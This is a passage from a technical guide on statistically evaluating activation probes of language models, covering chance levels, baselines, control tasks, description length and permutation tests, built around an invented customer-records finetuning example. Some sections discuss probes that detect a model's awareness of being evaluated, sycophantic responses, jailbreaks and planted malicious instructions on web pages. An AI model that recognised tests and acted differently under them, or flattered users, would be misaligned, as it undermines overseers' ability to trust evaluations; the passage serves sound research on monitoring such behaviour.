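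Rescaling does not make fields fully comparable, because scores vary by chance more in some fields than in others. With 200 test customers, the rescaled accuracy of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.03 for occupation, 0.04 for country and 0.07 for the loan, so a rescaled score of 0.07 is unremarkable for the loan but fairly unusual for occupation. For premium, with only 20 subscribers, the standard deviation of rescaled balanced accuracy is about 0.12 if the probe predicts yes half the time.

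Label noise also affects the fields differently. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a probe that always finds the true value has an accuracy of 90%. Its rescaled score is 0.88 for country but only 0.80 for the loan.

The model may also have learned some fields less well than others, or in a form that is harder to read. Karvonen and colleagues found that models finetuned on invented personas answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The researchers suggest that the models' activations may not represent these facts robustly.

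Rescaled accuracy also does not measure how much information a probe recovers. A probe that always narrows eight occupations down to the right four, then guesses among them, has a rescaled accuracy of 0.14. A probe that always gets the two-valued loan field right has a rescaled accuracy of 1, although both probes halve the number of possibilities.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) replaces both ends of the scale. The lower end is the score achievable from a simple part of the input, and the upper end is the best score achievable from the whole input. In one test, a small model had to combine the results of several studies, and the probe's R² for a quantity the model needed fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The best achievable R² had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe still recovered about four-fifths of the available range. Outside such controlled tasks, the upper end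 is usually unknown, and the method becomes unstable when the two ends are close together. For a probe that predicted chat users' education, an accuracy of 0.96 against a lower end of 0.97 gave a rescaled score of −0.24.

The scoring rule can also change the chance level, which is one divided by the number of classes only for a single guess. Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into another prompt and has a model complete the text. It produced one answer per layer and got credit if any of them was right. When the researchers shuffled the personas' attributes, it still scored 0.24 for sport and 0.27 for board game, but at most 0.01 for food and drink. They attribute the difference to the small number of well-known sports and board games, which makes a correct guess by luck likely over many attempts.

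### Averages over fields

A single average over the six fields can hide the main finding. Suppose the customer probes have these scores, with AUC for the first five fields and the concordance index for year of birth:

| Sex | Country | Premium | Occupation | Loan | Year of birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

The median is 0.505 and the mean is 0.565. Anyone who saw only the median would conclude that the probes had found nothing, although the loan score is about ten standard deviations above chance. The mean is hardly better, because it would be the same if all six fields had a weak score of 0.565 instead of one field having a strong score. A median over several benchmarks can also hide a strong result on one of them.

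Karvonen and colleagues cite the linear probes of Li and colleagues as reaching "only 25% accuracy", which matches the mean of six attributes that ranged from 0.18 to 0.38. Requiring every field to be right is stricter than averaging. If a probe is 90% accurate on the loan and at chance on sex and country, it gets all three right for only about 9% of customers.

An evaluation should report every field's score, along with that field's chance level and number of test customers. Reporting only the best field would overstate the probe's performance, because the highest of six scores is often above chance by luck and needs a correction for testing several fields.

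### Correlated fields

A probe may predict one field by detecting another. Suppose that 8 of the 25 lawyers, 8 of the 25 doctors and 4 of the other 150 customers have a premium subscription. A probe that gives lawyers and doctors a high score and everyone else a low one has an AUC of 0.81 for premium, even if the activations contain nothing about subscriptions.

The check compares customers only within the same occupation, or stratum. It pairs each lawyer who has a subscription with each lawyer who doesn't, and does the same for the other occupations. The within-stratum AUC is the share of pairs ranked correctly, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for the probe just described because that probe gives everyone in an occupation the same score. If the four other subscribers have different occupations, 368 of the original 3,600 pairs remain, but the AUC's standard deviation at chance rises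 only from about 0.07 to 0.08.

The activations may contain information about subscriptions even if the within-stratum AUC is near 0.5. The probe may have relied on occupation because that was easier to learn from its training customers. It is worth retraining the probe on customers among whom every occupation has the same share of subscribers, then repeating the check.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) trained probes to distinguish wording associated with men from wording associated with women. Each prompt also ended with a man's or a woman's name, so the researchers split the prompts into strata by the name's gender and trained separate probes on each. The wording remained easy to detect in both strata, which rules out the name's gender as the explanation.

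When strata would be too small, one can give a probe the true occupation and test whether adding the activations improves its premium predictions. Garg applies this approach, called conditional probing, to a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe on the activations predicted whether a square was black, white or empty with 74.5% accuracy. But a probe given only a summary of which player had placed each disc, ignoring later flips, reached 76.8%, and adding the activations did not improve it. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", adding the activations raised accuracy from 81% to 99%.

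A company that invents its own records can avoid most of the problem by assigning each field independently before finetuning. Names should also be assigned independently, since they can indicate sex and country.

### Metrics by type of field

| Type of field | Main metric | Companion metric | Chance level (main; companion) | Commonest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, equal classes (sex, loan) | AUC | Balanced accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance | 0.5; 0.5 | Choosing the threshold on the test customers |
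| Yes or no, one class rare (premium) | AUC | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 0.5; 0.05 | Reporting raw accuracy, which is 0.90 for always answering no |
| Several unordered values (country, occupation) | Hand and Till's M | Balanced accuracy, with recall for each class | 0.5; 0.20 for country, 0.125 for occupation | Comparing raw accuracy between fields with different numbers of classes |
| Several values, some rare | Hand and Till's M | Macro F1, with recall for each class | 0.5; found by shuffling labels | Using a weighted average that hides failure on rare classes |
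| Number (year of birth) | Concordance index or rank correlation | R² on held-out customers, with mean error in years | 0.5 or 0; 0 or below | Cutting the numbers into classes and counting near misses as plain errors |

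## What a probe's score should be compared with

A score well above chance does not by itself show that finetuning taught the model a field, so it has to be compared with other scores. Suppose the customer probes reach an AUC of 0.95 for sex and 0.78 for premium subscription:

| AUC | Sex | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the finetuned model | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Probe on the base model | 0.93 | 0.50 |
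| Classifier that sees only the text | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Length of the customer's name | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels, average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Most customers' sex can be inferred from their names, and the base model had already learned which names usually belong to women. Nothing in the prompts indicates who has a premium subscription, and a probe on the base model predicts this no better than chance. So only the score for premium subscription is good evidence that the model learned the field in finetuning.

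### The base model

The gain over the base model is the finetuned model's score minus the base model's score, measured with the same texts, labels and kind of probe. It is 0.28 for premium and 0.02 for sex. With 100 women and 100 men, an AUC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.016, so a gain of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. This small gain also doesn't show that the model failed to learn the customers' sex, because the base model's score left room for a gain of only 0.07. A more sensitive test would use only customers whose names are ambiguous or misleading.

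The base model needs its own probe, trained on its own activations. Running the finetuned model's probe on the base model could make the base score too low, because finetuning can change the direction in which a model represents a property. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured such changes for harmful requests. In eight models derived from four base models, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Probes trained on the base models still worked on the derived models, and AUC on the XSTest prompts changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. In the four derived models that were reasoning models, directions for 38 labels unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts. A changed direction is therefore weak evidence that finetuning affected the probed property.

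A probe on a finetuned model can score far above chance but barely higher than a probe on the base model. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) describes probes trained to predict a three-way label for the state of the evidence when a model answers questions from retrieved documents. It reports an accuracy of 0.75 for the base model, OLMo-2-1B, and 0.77 to 0.78 for its three finetuned versions. Guessing would give 0.33, so each finetuned model's score looks high on its own, but it is at most 0.03 above the base model's.

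The baseline should also have the same choice of layers and settings as the probe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) tested an activation oracle, a copy of a language model finetuned to answer questions about activations inserted into it. The best of 18 ways of scoring its answers gave a median AUC of 0.632 over four benchmarks. The same scoring method gave 0.362 for the copy without the oracle training, so the training appeared to add 0.27. When the untrained copy was also scored with its own best method of the 18, it reached 0.580 and the gain fell to 0.05. Part of the 0.27 gain arose because the first baseline was below 0.5.

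Even a real gain over the base model may not come from the property being tested. If premium customers have more records in the finetuning data than others, the model may become more familiar with their names, and a probe could detect that familiarity instead of the subscription. The base model has never seen the records, so comparing with it cannot reveal this problem. The company can avoid it by giving every customer the same number of records.

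### The text and simple cues

A text-only classifier uses the same training and test customers as the probe, but its input is the prompts instead of the activations. The usual choice is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count how often each word occurs and give more weight to words that few texts contain. For customer names, short sequences of letters would work better than whole words, because a name that isn't in the training set may have the same ending as one that is.

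On some datasets this classifier does nearly as well as a probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that it detected sycophantic responses from two models with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the activation probes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The probe's advantage can also vary between test sets. On XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, Tsatsos found that probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. On another set the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

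A probe looks better than it is when it is compared with a weak text classifier. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.814 for a probe on the smaller of two models. That is 0.059 higher than a logistic regression on text features, but only 0.035 higher than a more flexible classifier on the same features. A text classifier can also be weak because it has too little training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the text classifier's AUC for toxicity was 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) takes the probe's peak score and subtracts the score of the strongest baseline that doesn't use activations. Subtracting the strongest baseline is sensible, although using the peak score favours the probe.

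A probe and a baseline can score equally well while using different information. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct. The activations alone gave an AUC of 0.683, and a baseline of question features and the model's output probabilities gave 0.681. The first attempt to combine them failed because the few baseline features got almost no weight beside 24,576 activation values. Compressing the activations first solved this, and adding them to the baseline then raised AUC by about 0.05. In 73 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline.

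The text-only score can also explain a gain over the base model. Finetuning might make the model carry a customer's name forward to the token that the probe uses. The sex probe's score could then rise from 0.80 to 0.95 even if the model hadn't learned anyone's sex. A text-only score of 0.92 would show that the names could account for most of that gain.

Simple cues such as prompt length are worth testing separately, because they show what the probe might be using. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to tell test prompts from ordinary use. They compared their chosen probe with three baselines:

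| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random probe at the same layer | 0.517 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the probe detects meaningful features of evaluation awareness. The baselines rule out length and special characters as the main explanation for its score. However, the researchers picked the best of 80 layers using the same test data, which favours the probe, and prompts can differ in many ways besides length and special characters.

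A probe can score well by detecting the format of a prompt instead of the property being studied. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from chat prompts of matched length. When a language model rewrote chat prompts in benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. It also missed all the conversational prompts that stood in for evaluations. Training on both formats in both classes cut the false positive rate to 7.2% and eliminated the misses. The new probe may still have detected the prompts' source, since every ordinary-use prompt came from one collection of chats.

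Often the best way to check whether a probe relies on a suspected cue is to test it on negatives that share the cue. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe to detect malicious instructions shown as a banner on a web page. It separated pages with the banner from clean pages almost perfectly. When they replaced the malicious text with gibberish in the same position, font and colour, the probe could not reliably tell the two kinds of banner apart. The test used only 20 pairs, so the probe may still have had a moderate ability to distinguish them.

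In the customer records, all customers appear in the same five prompts, so the main cues are the length of each name, its first letter and the number of tokens it takes up. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), whose probes predict whether a model knows a fact, is a good example of how to report checks for such cues. Question length alone gave an AUC of at most 0.58, and the popularity of the subject gave at most 0.60. The largest model's probe still reached 0.831 after resampling to match question lengths.

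### Random directions and shuffled labels

A random direction is a list of probe weights drawn at random instead of fitted. Comparing a probe with random directions tests whether almost any direction would separate the classes as well as the probe does. This can happen when the classes differ along the few directions in which activations vary most. The comparison needs the full range of scores from many random directions, because their average AUC can be close to 0.5 even if individual directions score 0.2 or 0.8. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports two layers where a probe's AUC was above the range for shuffled labels but inside the range for random directions, and does not count either layer as a signal.

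A probe's score can also be compared with the score of a probe trained on a random projection of the same activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compresses each activation to 64 random combinations of its numbers and trains a new probe on them. As the paper notes, the new probe's score is not a chance baseline, because the compressed activations keep some of the original information.

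A probe trained on shuffled labels should score close to chance on average. If it does not, a leak between training and test data or a scoring error may be the cause. But shuffling removes the relation between the labels and every cue, so this test cannot show which cue the real probe used. In the web-page study, the shuffled-label score was near chance, but for instructions planted in text, a baseline of four features, including the added prompt length, had a perfect AUC because every planted instruction made its prompt longer.

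In the customer records, all five prompts about a customer must get the same shuffled label. If the company shuffles the labels of the 1,000 prompts individually, a probe cannot score higher by recognising a customer, so the test with shuffled labels won't reveal a leak between the training and test sets.

### New customers instead of new prompts

Testing a probe on new prompts about the customers it was trained on inflates the score and can hide what the model learned in finetuning. On the premium field, a probe that relies on customers' names might score 0.99 on the finetuned model and 0.98 on the base model. The gain would be only 0.01, whereas it is 0.28 when the probe is tested on new customers.

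The test set should exclude anything that would let a probe recognise cases from training. Tsatsos held out whole types of XSTest prompt together with their unsafe counterparts, because the two share alarming words. A probe trained on "How can I kill a Python process?" was therefore never tested on its counterpart about killing a person.

The company can also invent people who are in neither the finetuning data nor the probe's training data and label them by the same procedure. If the premium probe scores at chance on these people, its score of 0.78 depends on what the model learned about individual customers. If it scores above chance, the model or the probe has probably learned a pattern in the records, such as more subscriptions among people with certain names.

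### Telling a finetuned model from its base

A company might instead train a probe to tell the finetuned model's activations from the base model's. A high score would show very little about customer records, since the probe can use anything that finetuning changed, even the typical size of the activations. Finetuning on cookery recipes would probably make the two models just as easy to tell apart. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that finetuning on a narrow topic leaves readable traces in the differences between the two models' activations, so the probe would likely score almost perfectly. The gain over the base model avoids this problem, because each probe compares customers within one model.

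### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers were already worried in the 2010s that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself instead of revealing what a model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word v in the vocabulary a random tag C(v) and used it wherever the word appeared:

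control labels for a sentence x₁, …, x_T = C(x₁), …, C(x_T)

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only succeed on the control task by memorising the tag of each word. The results in percentages were:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
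| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large network is much better at memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0).

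A control task for the customers would give each customer a random yes or no, train the probe on three of the five prompts and test it on the other two. This control is not useful when the test customers are new, because the probe cannot learn their random labels. Hewitt and Liang note that control accuracy on words missing from the training data can only be at chance. Selectivity is then the score minus chance. With R², selectivity can exceed the real score, because the control R² can be negative. This happened in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), where the test phrases were all new.

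Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raised a more basic objection in *Probing via Prompting*. A control task is supposed to measure only the probe's capacity to memorise, so its score should hardly depend on the model. They tested this on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. With a method in which the model itself predicts the label after a trained prefix, control accuracy was 74.48% on the pretrained model but only 7.66% on the random one. With a linear probe, it was 48.75% and 35.76%. Control accuracy thus depends partly on how clearly a model represents the identity of each word.

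The objection matters for finetuning because a model that has learned to tell customers apart more clearly may score higher on the control task, which lowers selectivity even though the model has learned more. Selectivity can also be negative for a property that a model represents. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports negative selectivity for two measures of sentence structure because word identity was easier to read from the activations, although selectivity still rose steadily during training.

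Control tasks remain standard in 2026, and Barez and colleagues recommend that probing studies report them. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows why they are needed. Its nonlinear probes for the colour of objects ranked the right answer in their top ten at least 82% of the time in all six models. But the control probes did as well or better in every model, so the researchers rejected all six results.

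Researchers have also adapted the method to control for particular cues. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct direct answer. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by a mean AUC difference of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other. The company could likewise shuffle subscriptions within each occupation.

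### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that includes how hard the labels are to learn. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels. If the activations show a clear pattern, the receiver can predict most labels and the message is short.

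The online code sends the labels in blocks. The first block has t₁ labels, each with K possible values, and costs t₁ log₂ K bits. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. For example, take 400 training customers and the loan field. The first 50 labels cost 50 bits. If the next 50 cost 0.9 bits each, the next 100 cost 0.7 and the last 200 cost 0.55, the total is 275 bits, compared with 400 without a probe.

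The variational code counts the cost of the probe directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(label | activation)]

Here α is a distribution over probe weights fixed in advance, and β is the distribution after fitting. The first term, the divergence between them, is the code length of the probe, and the second is the code length of the labels given the probe. The online code is easier to use because it only requires training ordinary probes on increasing amounts of data.

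On ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, Voita and Titov's probe was 97.5% accurate on the real tags and 91.9% accurate on the control tags, a fairly small difference. The online code was 96 kilobits long for the real tags and 515 for the control tags. On the embeddings themselves, accuracy was higher for the control tags (96.3% compared with 93.7%), but their code was still longer (302 kilobits compared with 173). Description length distinguished the two tasks without any tuning of the probe's size.

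When one value of a field is rare, the probe's code length should be compared with the code length from always predicting the field's average rate. For the premium field, always predicting the average rate of 10% takes 0.47 bits per customer. Compared with one bit per customer, this looks like a compression of more than two to one, although it uses nothing from the activations.

The method is still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes probes scored with both codes, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) applies the online code to finetuning itself. But a short code shows only that a field is easy to read from the activations. The sex field would have a short code in the base model too, so description length should also be compared with the base model's.

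### Labels that describe where a text came from

All these comparisons depend on the labels describing the property being probed for. Researchers studying evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, often label prompts by source instead, counting benchmark prompts as evaluations and user chats as ordinary use. Donnelly and colleagues object that users also test models, and that a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request.

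The choice of label can greatly change how well a probe appears to perform. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (August 2026) built a probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In six models, the probe's AUC at the best layer was above 0.70 for separating prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real user chats. They then had another language model rate responses to 1,000 MASK prompts from 0 to 3 for how clearly each showed awareness of being tested. The rank correlation between probe scores and these ratings stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

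Both results can be true because the AUC compares prompts from two sources, while the correlation compares prompts within one. If MASK prompts score on average 0.75 standard deviations higher than chats, the AUC is about 0.70 even if the differences among MASK prompts are pure noise. The probe could be detecting the benchmark's subject or style. Heidari and colleagues consider this unlikely because the 16 pairs differ only in their references to users and evaluators, but the low correlation means it can't be ruled out.

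The correlation is also low partly because at least 93.9% of the ratings were zero. For a yes-or-no label with a share p of positives, and scores without ties,

rank correlation = 2√3 × √(p(1 − p)) × (AUC − 0.5)

With 5% positives, a perfect ranking has a correlation of only 0.38, and a correlation of 0.19 corresponds to an AUC of 0.75. The stronger evidence against the probe is that in four of the six models, the highest correlation from ten random directions per layer exceeded the probe's highest. The ratings were also unreliable. When Heidari and colleagues changed the instructions and used a scale from 0 to 100, the share of nonzero ratings for the finetuned Olmo models rose from about 3–6% to 57–67%.

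Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a "§" to its answer when it recognises an evaluation, and labelled each prompt by whether the symbol appeared. They tested a direction from Hua and colleagues, whose 16 prompt pairs Heidari and colleagues had also used. The direction's AUC was between 0.44 and 0.50 on three of four benchmarks and 0.931 on the fourth, where a prompt's opening word alone predicts the label with an AUC of 0.973. The symbol is only a trained sign of recognition, but it does vary between prompts from the same source.

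The premium labels have a similar weakness, because they reflect the company's records and the model may have learned only some of what is in them. The company can ask the finetuned model in separate prompts whether each test customer has a subscription, and use the answers as a second set of labels. The most informative customers are those whose records differ from the model's answers. If the probe tends to agree with the model's answers about them, it is probably detecting what the model learned, including its mistakes.

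## Testing whether one field is detected above chance

An AUC measured on 200 test customers depends partly on chance, so even a useless probe will rarely have an AUC of exactly 0.5. Suppose the loan probe has an AUC of 0.58. The null hypothesis is that its scores are unrelated to who has a loan. If so, every way of assigning the 100 loans to the 200 customers was equally likely. The p-value is the probability of an AUC of at least 0.58 if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, though a study that tests many fields or layers needs a stricter threshold.

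### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates the p-value by shuffling the labels many times:

1. Compute the AUC with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the customers. There are still 100 borrowers, but they are now a random 100.
3. Compute the AUC with the shuffled labels. If the same customers train and test the probe, as in cross-validation, first refit the probe with the shuffled labels and repeat every other step that used the labels, such as choosing a layer.
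4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the number of shuffles, b, with an AUC at least as large as the real one.
5. Compute p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

If 25 of 999 shuffles reach an AUC of 0.58, p is 26/1,000, or 0.026. The formula adds 1 to both counts because the real labelling is itself one of the possible arrangements. Without this addition, p could be 0, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. The same procedure works for any metric, including Hand and Till's M for country and R² for year of birth.

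The number of shuffles limits how small p can be. Zhao used 200 shuffles to test the probes for the sentence scores and the seven tiers, so the smallest possible p was 1/201, or 0.00498. All ten tests gave this value, although R² for the scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across the five models. This p-value means that no shuffle matched the real result, but it doesn't measure how strong the signal is. A small number of shuffles also makes p imprecise. With 999 shuffles, an estimate of 0.026 has a standard error of about 0.005, so running more is useful when p is close to the significance threshold.

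### Shuffling the labels with and without refitting

If the training and test customers are separate, one can keep the fitted probe and shuffle only the test labels, which tests whether that probe's scores are related to the labels. Refitting after each shuffle tests the whole procedure of fitting and scoring. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2020), in *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing*, show that both methods keep the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level. They expect refitting to have more power (a higher probability of detecting a real effect), because a fixed classifier's accuracy can take fewer values when only the test labels change.

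That advantage disappears with AUC if no two customers have the same score. The AUC then has the same null distribution whatever the probe's weights are, so refitting only adds computing time. For the customer records, where the training customers are never in the test set, shuffling the test labels is enough. A non-significant result may still be due to an unlucky training set.

In cross-validation, each customer's label helps train the probes that score other customers, so shuffling the labels after scoring leaves the scores dependent on the real labels. Researchers have studied this problem in multi-voxel pattern analysis (MVPA), which trains classifiers on brain scans. In simulations, *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* (2021) found only one valid strategy, rerunning the entire cross-validation on each shuffled dataset. The labels can be shuffled once before the data are split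 or separately within each fold, and *MVPA permutation schemes* notes that the first option preserves more of the dataset's structure.

### The standard deviation of AUC under the null hypothesis

For AUC there is also a formula that needs no shuffling. With n₁ positives, n₀ negatives and no ties, the AUC of a useless probe has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀))

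With 100 borrowers and 100 non-borrowers, the standard deviation of the AUC at chance is √(201/120,000), or 0.041. An AUC of 0.58 is 0.08 above chance, so z = 0.08/0.041, or about 1.95. The normal distribution gives a one-sided p of about 0.025, in line with the permutation test.

A one-sided test is appropriate when the probe's sign comes from the training data, because only a high AUC then counts as success. A two-sided test, which would also count an AUC of 0.42 or lower, gives a p of 0.051. This result is significant at the 5% level only under the one-sided test, so the researcher has to choose the test before seeing the score.

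### Customers as the unit of analysis

The formula assumes that the scores are independent, so it is wrong to apply it to all 1,000 activations in the test set. There are five activations for each customer, and if the probe scores one prompt about a customer too high, it will probably score the other four too high as well. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, the formula would give a standard deviation of 0.018, and the same AUC of 0.58 would misleadingly have a z of 4.4 and a p of less than one in 100,000.

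The size of the error depends on how similar the scores are within a customer. With m prompts per customer and a correlation of r between the ranks of two prompts about the same customer, the variance of AUC under the null hypothesis is about 1 + (m − 1)r times what the formula gives. If r is 1, the extra prompts add no information. The variance is then five times as large, which brings the standard deviation back to 0.041. The table shows what happens to an AUC of 0.58, and how often a useless probe would pass a one-sided 5% test that treats the prompts as independent:

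| Correlation within a customer | Correct standard deviation | Correct z | False positives in the naive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 4.4 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.032 | 2.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.041 | 1.95 | 23% |

Averaging each customer's five scores before computing the AUC avoids this error. The extra prompts are still useful because averaging removes some noise and may raise the AUC. If the prompts have to stay separate, each shuffle must move a customer's five labels together.

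*The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* (Schreiber and Krekelberg, 2013) shows that shuffling single labels without regard to such groups makes significant results too common. Schreiber and Krekelberg simulated brain scans in which two conditions alternated in 32-second blocks but the underlying signal was pure noise. The scanner's signal changes slowly, so measurements within a block resemble each other, much like prompts about one customer. Because the real labels came in blocks, right and wrong answers did too, and accuracy varied more than it did with the scattered shuffled labels. Shuffling whole blocks, with equal numbers from each condition, gave significant results in 5% of the simulated experiments, as it should.

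### Whole models as the unit of analysis

For a property of a whole model, such as having been finetuned on customer records, the unit is the model. Suppose the company has three models with the property and three similar ones without it. The label "yes" can be assigned to three of the six models in 20 ways. If a probe trained on other models ranks these six perfectly, only the true labels give a score that high, so p is 1/20, or 0.05. This is the lowest p possible with these six models, even with thousands of activations from each.

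If the probe is also trained on the six models, through cross-validation, the smallest possible p is usually higher. Swapping every "yes" with every "no" normally gives a mirror-image probe with exactly the same score, so at least two of the 20 arrangements match the best result and p is at least 0.10. With four models on each side there are 70 arrangements, and the smallest possible p is 0.014 for a probe trained elsewhere and 0.029 for a refitted one. With five on each side, the limits are 0.004 and 0.008.

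These calculations assume that, under the null hypothesis, every assignment of the labels to the models is equally likely. This assumption fails if the three models with the property were also finetuned for longer or started from a different base model, which is another reason to match the comparison models closely.

### Confidence intervals

The standard deviation under the null hypothesis is the right one for testing against 0.5, but a confidence interval needs a standard error that allows for a real signal. The DeLong method, which dates from 1988, computes it from the test scores. For each positive, find the share of negatives that score lower, V. For each negative, find the share of positives that score higher, W. Ties count as half. Both sets of shares have a mean equal to the AUC, and

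standard error = √(variance of V / n₁ + variance of W / n₀)

Of the seven customers used earlier, the three borrowers have V values of 1, 3/4 and 3/4, and the four non-borrowers have W values of 1/3, 1, 1 and 1. The standard error is √(0.0208/3 + 0.1111/4), or 0.19. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the AUC, from 0.47 to 1.20. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the normal approximation is poor for this small sample. It works much better for the loan probe, where the standard error is about 0.04 and the interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.66.

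The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by resampling. For the loan field, it draws 100 borrowers and 100 non-borrowers at random with replacement, so some customers appear more than once and others not at all. Each sample includes all five prompts for every customer drawn. The procedure computes the AUC for, say, 2,000 such samples and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those AUCs as the ends of the interval. Drawing single prompts instead of customers would make the interval too narrow, for the same reason that shuffling single prompts makes p too small.

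Mishra and colleagues resampled whole medical facts in this way, keeping the correct and the incorrect statement about each fact together in all 1,000 resamples. They say that treating the two statements as independent would make the intervals too narrow, but it could also make them too wide. Resampling whole facts avoids both errors. The intervals can be too wide because the two statements have opposite labels. If an unusual question raises both scores, the effects on AUC largely cancel, and an analysis that ignores the pairing overstates the uncertainty.

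Both kinds of interval treat the fitted probe as fixed, so they reflect how its AUC would vary with different test customers, but not how the AUC would vary if the probe were trained on different customers. To include both sources of variation, the company would also have to resample the training customers and refit the probe each time.

### Testing a gain over the base model

A significant score for the finetuned model and a non-significant one for the base model do not show that the gain is significant. The difference must be tested directly, as Schreiber and Krekelberg point out for comparisons between two brain areas. Comparing confidence intervals by eye is not a good substitute. Mishra and colleagues note that non-overlapping intervals are a conservative sign of a real difference, so two scores may differ even when their intervals overlap.

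The two probes score the same customers, so the test should be paired. To extend the DeLong method to this case, we compute V and W for each customer with both probes, subtract the base value from the finetuned value, and put the variances of these differences into the same formula. The result is the standard error of the gain. A bootstrap can also estimate this standard error by computing both AUCs from every resample and recording the difference.

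The test can also be run as a permutation test, which converts each probe's scores to ranks, then swaps each customer's finetuned and base ranks with probability one half. Repeating the swaps many times shows how large a gain would arise by chance if it made no difference which model a rank came from.

Suppose the loan probe's AUC is 0.58 on the finetuned model and 0.50 on the base model. If the errors in the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gain is about 0.041 and z is about 2.0. If the errors are uncorrelated, the standard error is 0.057 and z is 1.4. Pairing helps most for fields such as sex, where both probes respond to the same names. For the loan field, the base probe may not be picking up any consistent signal, in which case subtracting its score mainly adds noise.

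The company can avoid that loss if it assigned the loans at random, independently of names and the other fields. The base model then has no information about who has a loan, so the correct comparison is exactly 0.5 and the simple test with z = 1.95 applies. The base model's score is still worth reporting as a check for leaks. For sex, or any other field that a name may help predict, only the paired test makes the right comparison.

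### Binomial tests and cross-validated accuracy

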